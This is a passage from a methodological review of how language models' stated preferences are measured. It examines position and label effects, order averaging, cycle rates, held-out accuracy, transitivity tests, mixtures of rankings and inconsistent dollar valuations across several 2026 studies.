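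Factual questions are a useful control because a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on who will read about it. Claude's answers about life expectancy differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of contexts. Results for individual pairs of countries suggest that almost all of this difference came from one close comparison, between Saudi Arabia and the United States. There, the context acted much like a position effect, deciding a near tie that the model should have decided on the facts.

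*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of films for each of four wordings, using 4,000 comparisons per wording and model. Three of the wordings ask which film is better in slightly different terms. The fourth asks which would suit an audience, and it serves as another kind of control because the researchers expect it to produce a different ranking. Its correlation with the other rankings shows how much the results change when the question itself changes, and the differences between paraphrases can be compared with that change. Anthropic's question about helpfulness can serve the same purpose.

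Averaging over contexts is less satisfactory than averaging over option orders. Two options have only two orders, so it is natural to weight them equally, but nobody has a complete list of the tasks in which a model might face a decision, so the average depends on which contexts are included. For Llama 3.3 70B, the North's average lead on subjective traits is 2.1 places over the five contexts. Leaving out the video blog script would raise the lead to 2.4, and adding a second context like the script would lower it to 1.8.

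## How large the artifacts are next to the measured coherence

The claim that language models have coherent preferences rests mainly on three measurements by Mazeika and colleagues. Across 23 models, the more capable ones expressed more confident preferences, their preferences contained fewer cycles (below 1 per cent in the largest), and a fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* later repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Over its 28 fits, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889.

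In other experiments, swapping two options changed 40 per cent or more of the answers. Both findings can be true of the same model, because the studies treat the two orders differently and ask about different pairs.

### What the three measures record after averaging

Mazeika and colleagues interpret rising confidence as a sign that preferences become more complete. They measure confidence after pooling the answers from both orders, so a pair for which the model always answers "A" counts as showing no confidence, however firm each answer was.

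Suppose a model gives the same letter in both orders for 60 per cent of pairs and picks the same option in both orders for the rest. If confidence is the probability of the more popular option, it averages 0.70. If the share of pairs that get the same letter falls to 10 per cent, average confidence rises to 0.95, even if the model ranks the options exactly as before. Part of the rise in confidence therefore comes from weaker position effects. Mazeika and colleagues also link the two, citing their confidence results as evidence that order matters less in larger models.

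Multiple-choice tests show a similar trend. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.98, even when they measured flip rates and accuracy on separate questions or orderings. A flip rate can fall because the position effect shrinks or because the preferences grow stronger. A fit with a position term could distinguish these causes, but the confidence measure cannot.

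For cycles, averaging is a fair treatment. If *p<sub>xy</sub>* is the order-averaged probability of choosing *x* over *y*, and the choices are independent, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes is

$$P(\text{cycle}) = p_{xy}\,p_{yz}\,p_{zx} + p_{yx}\,p_{zy}\,p_{xz}$$

A model that always answers "A" scores 0.25, the same as one that chooses at random. Without averaging, it could have looked perfectly coherent. If the researcher had ordered the options in every pair by a single master list, the model would always have chosen the outcome higher on that list, and its choices would have contained no cycles.

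A model can have a low cycle rate and still flip on many pairs. Suppose its choice flips only when two utilities are close, and is consistent on all other pairs. A set of three outcomes can then produce a cycle only if at least two of its pairs flip, and such sets do so a quarter of the time. If the utilities follow a normal distribution and a small share *f* of random pairs flips, about √3 × *f*² of the sets contain two or more such pairs. The probability of a cycle is therefore about 0.43*f*², which stays below 1 per cent for *f* up to about 15 per cent. Random variation in the other answers would add cycles and lower that limit.

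Averaging affects held-out accuracy differently, because an evenly split pair has no winner to predict. Suppose position decides 20 of 100 held-out pairs, so each averages to a tie, and the fitted scores predict the other 80 correctly. Accuracy is 100 per cent if the researcher leaves out the ties and 90 per cent if each counts as half correct. To compare accuracy between studies, a reader needs to know how many held-out pairs were near 0.5 and how each study scored them.

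### The same model on easy and hard pairs

The choice of outcomes also affects accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used four lists of outcomes. Three described saving different numbers of people or animals, such as 1,000 people of a given religion or 60 people from a given country. The fourth contained policy proposals.

| Outcomes | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| People of different religions | 0.986 |
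| Animals of different species | 0.937 |
| People from different countries | 0.934 |
| Policies | 0.921 |

The rankings of outcomes that save people depended mostly on the number saved. In all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes for religion each saved 1,000 people, and the three lowest each saved one. The pattern was the same for countries, where the highest-ranked outcomes each saved 60 people and the lowest each saved one. Within a single religion, species or country, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998.

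A model can therefore achieve high accuracy on such a list without a stable preference between countries. Suppose each country appears with eight different numbers of people, and the model always saves the larger group but chooses at random when the groups are equal. About seven in eight random pairs involve different numbers, so a scale based on numbers alone would predict those choices and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 94 per cent. The policies have no such numbers, so an accuracy of 0.921 on that list is better evidence of a consistent ranking.

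Concentrating on close pairs has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has 500 outcomes and the position effect exceeds the score gap in 6,240 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

| Pairs in the sample | Flip rate | Best possible accuracy with one random order per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 5% | 97.5% |
| The closest ninth of all pairs | 45% | 77.5% |

The closest ninth contains 13,860 pairs, including all 6,240 that flip. The last column assumes that the scores rank every pair correctly and so mispredict only half of the flipping pairs. One study could report that the model is highly coherent and another that its choices are fragile, without either being wrong. *How AI Systems Think About Education* avoided selecting pairs by asking about all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios.

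*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that the position effect varied widely within a single task. Thirty models chose between short-term and long-term options in prompts with different time horizons or none. In the tabulated results for prompts with no horizon, 92 to 98 per cent of answers stayed the same when the option order was swapped. For most model families, the position effect peaked in a range of horizons the paper calls the reasoning zone, and for Claude models it peaked at 20 to 50 years.

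The effect of option order also depends on the number and kind of answers. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a study of models that pick from a fixed list of answers, reordering the options changed 4.7 per cent of answers on one dataset when there were two options and 17.0 per cent when there were twenty. The paper attributes the increase to the model's growing uncertainty. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested similar models on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. One model, JEV, flipped on only 1 per cent of the questions, but it almost always declined to pick either group, so few of its answers could flip. Another model, Laya, almost never declined and flipped on 22 to 33 per cent.

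### The artifacts on common scales

A flip rate counts only changes in the winner, so a second useful measure is how much an option's probability changes when it moves from one slot to the other. A third is the position term *b* divided by the standard deviation of the score gaps, which shows how large the position effect is next to the preferences. If the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, the flip rate is

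$$f = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|b|}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

so the ratio of *b* to σ can be worked out from the flip rate. For random pairs, σ is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the utilities themselves.

| Choices | Flip rate | Change in choice probability | Size of *b* relative to the spread of score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, knowledge of interest rates | 8.8% | 4 points (net) | 0.11 |
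| JEV, uncertainty about the debt ceiling | 8.5% | 0.3 points (net) | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, investment trade-offs | 14% | About 7 points | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 14B, investment trade-offs | 16% | About 16 points | 0.20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Pale Linen or Oyster | The one pair flips | 60 points | 1.7 times the pair's own gap |

The formula gives the ratios in the first four rows and, with each model's fitted *b*, the two probability changes for the investment trade-offs. These figures are rough because real score gaps may not follow a normal distribution and *b* can vary between pairs. The JEV figures for probability are net changes, so leans in opposite directions cancel out. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated identical requests, JEV's probabilities moved by an average of 1.2 points in either direction, so a net change of 0.3 points is negligible.

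The earlier formula for cycles converts a flip rate of 8.8 per cent on random pairs into a cycle probability of about 0.3 per cent, so JEV's position effect is compatible with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported. A flip rate of 14 per cent is close to the highest that would be compatible with it. The colour pair was a near tie, so it does not contradict their result either.

Many of the other artifacts cannot be put on these scales. Some are reported as a rank correlation (0.96 between two writing tasks), a shift in the average answer on a rating scale, or a change in an exchange rate, and none of these measures shows how many choices changed. The share of choices that changed after a paraphrase resembles a flip rate, but a paraphrase has no position term, and some of the changes are due to chance.

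*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses language models' choices between human-written and model-written texts, and reports another figure that is only partly comparable. Position decided 42 per cent of the items, which would imply a ratio of about 0.55. Including those items changed the share of wins for model-written text by 14.5 points on average and 42.4 at most. These are changes in a study's result rather than in the probability of one option.

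The same data show that balancing the order of the options does not always make comparisons fair. Position decided 72 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26 per cent of those involving other models' descriptions. This lowered the win share for its own descriptions from 83 to 63 per cent, so it seemed to favour them 19.5 points less than other models' descriptions. Among items that it decided the same way in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points. Over all the models in the analysis, however, position had almost no effect on the average difference.

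### Evidence from outside the two-option format

Some evidence for coherence comes from models' internal activations. Mazeika and colleagues recorded these while giving models the text of one outcome at a time, then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict each outcome's utility from the activations. As models grew, the probes came to predict choices nearly as well as the freely fitted utilities did. An outcome shown alone has no position or letter, so neither can affect the activations. However, the probes were trained using order-averaged choices, and they may detect something more general than a preference, such as how pleasant the outcome sounds.

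The same researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted utilities therefore help predict free-text answers, but they leave a large share of them unexplained.

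Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine open-weight models' preferences among flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the overall patterns changed little with temperature, wording or order. The models disagreed strongly with one another, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. This suggests that a large part of a measured preference comes from the model rather than the question.

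A consistent ranking may not affect anything else the model does. In the main test of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who could not see this part of the prompt preferred the texts written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to make a strong effort raised the equivalent figure to 76.8 per cent. The rankings had passed their consistency checks, so the artifacts do not explain this result. Coherent forced choices are therefore limited evidence about a model's motives.

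### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested coherence more strictly than a count of cycles does. They compared seven open-weight models on four tasks, which asked which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each at least half of the time, then

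$$p_{xz} \geq \max(p_{xy},\, p_{yz})$$

Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the horse with probability 0.60 and the horse over ten dollars with probability 0.80. It should then choose the kayak over ten dollars with probability at least 0.80. A probability of 0.70 would violate the condition by 0.10, although the choices contain no cycle.

Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all sets of three items and compared the average with those from 1,000 simulated datasets, in which the probability of a choice depended only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. When they pooled all wordings and both orders, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task.

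The excess remained significant when the test was repeated separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The median excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Violations within a single combination cannot result from pooling different wordings or orders.

However, fixing the order does not remove the position effect. Within each condition, the item earlier in the researchers' list came first in every pair or second in every pair. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, and being first adds 2. If the earlier item always comes first, item 1 beats item 2 by 0.5 in log-odds, item 2 beats item 3 by 0.5, and item 3 beats item 1 by 1. The model has a single consistent ranking, but the position effect produces a cycle in its measured preferences.

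The pooled data do not have this problem, because a constant position effect leaves the order-averaged probabilities consistent with one ranking. But they mix four wordings, each of which could produce a different ranking. A test that used a single wording and averaged over the two orders would rule out both explanations, but the published results do not include one.

The letters are another possible cause. Chawla and colleagues' published algorithm draws two letters for each pair and reuses them for every wording and order. If each letter stays with its option, a favoured letter would push all the answers for that pair in the same direction, whereas fresh random letters for every prompt would add only noise. Chawla and colleagues did not test separately for label effects.

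Chawla and colleagues also conclude that no single utility function with random noise can explain the violations. This is too broad, because the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own standard deviation. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1. The model then predicts a choice of *y* over *z* almost always, but of *x* over *z* only 69 per cent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, yet it comes from one utility function. Such a model cannot produce a cycle among the majority choices, such as the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

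The proposed explanation is that a model contains several rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. Suppose it uses the rankings *x*–*y*–*z*, *y*–*z*–*x* and *z*–*x*–*y* equally often. It then chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, as can happen with votes in an election.

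To test this, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with its own weight. They summarised the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
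| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Four of these figures come from fits that did not converge well: DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 on jokes, Qwen 2.5 on the runaway car, and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives. In simulations, the method was also less reliable at recovering five rankings than at recovering fewer, so the values near 5 are uncertain.

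The strongest evidence for the mixture is that it predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the runaway car and half-lives. Label effects cannot explain these gains, because letters drawn at random for one pair carry no information about another. Averaging over orders could explain some of them, because it produces probabilities that do not fit a single Bradley–Terry scale, and a mixture has more freedom to match them. But the comparison also included a single ranking with an allowance for random answers, which should capture part of this distortion.

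Some of the fitted rankings differ too much for that explanation. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Averaging over orders compresses preferences but does not move one city by 38 places. Chawla and colleagues interpret such cases as confusion about particular facts, because the cities have one correct order. For moral questions, they interpret multiple rankings as different systems of values.

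The mixture does not explain all the violations either. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the runaway car, but its median excess shortfall within a fixed wording and order was 0.033. A position effect could produce an excess like this, as the example with items 1, 2 and 3 shows.

### Dollar values that do not add up

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistencies between models' answers to two kinds of question. The models estimated what a described person would pay and did not state their own preferences. A model could have stable preferences itself and still make inconsistent guesses about someone else's.

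The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For one question, the model gave the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. For the other, it read two priced offers and gave the change in the second price that would make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for one room and $240 for another, and both cost $200. The second room's price would then have to fall by $60 to make the person indifferent. If the model answers $25 when asked directly for that reduction, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

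Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and found the best-fitting dollar value for every item. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with one kind of item and one description of a person. All nine groups were significantly inconsistent in five models, and four were in Qwen 3.6 27B. The error left after fitting averaged 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. These percentages do not show that hotels are harder to value, because the sets of questions had different structures.

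Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42 to 88 per cent of the 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six. The models were therefore more consistent about which offer the person would prefer than about how much more it was worth. Coherence measures based on cycles or held-out winners would miss most of this disagreement.

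Random variation does not explain these results, because the tests compare averages and allow for sampling error. The order of the offers might explain some of them. The study asked about each pair in only one direction, so a model could have favoured the second offer throughout. A bias worth $10 would add $10 to a direct comparison, but $160 to the sum of 16 small steps between the same two offers. In every model, Ford and colleagues found larger discrepancies with 8 or 16 steps than with 2, although other repeated errors would also add up. Asking each question in both directions would separate the effect of order from other causes.
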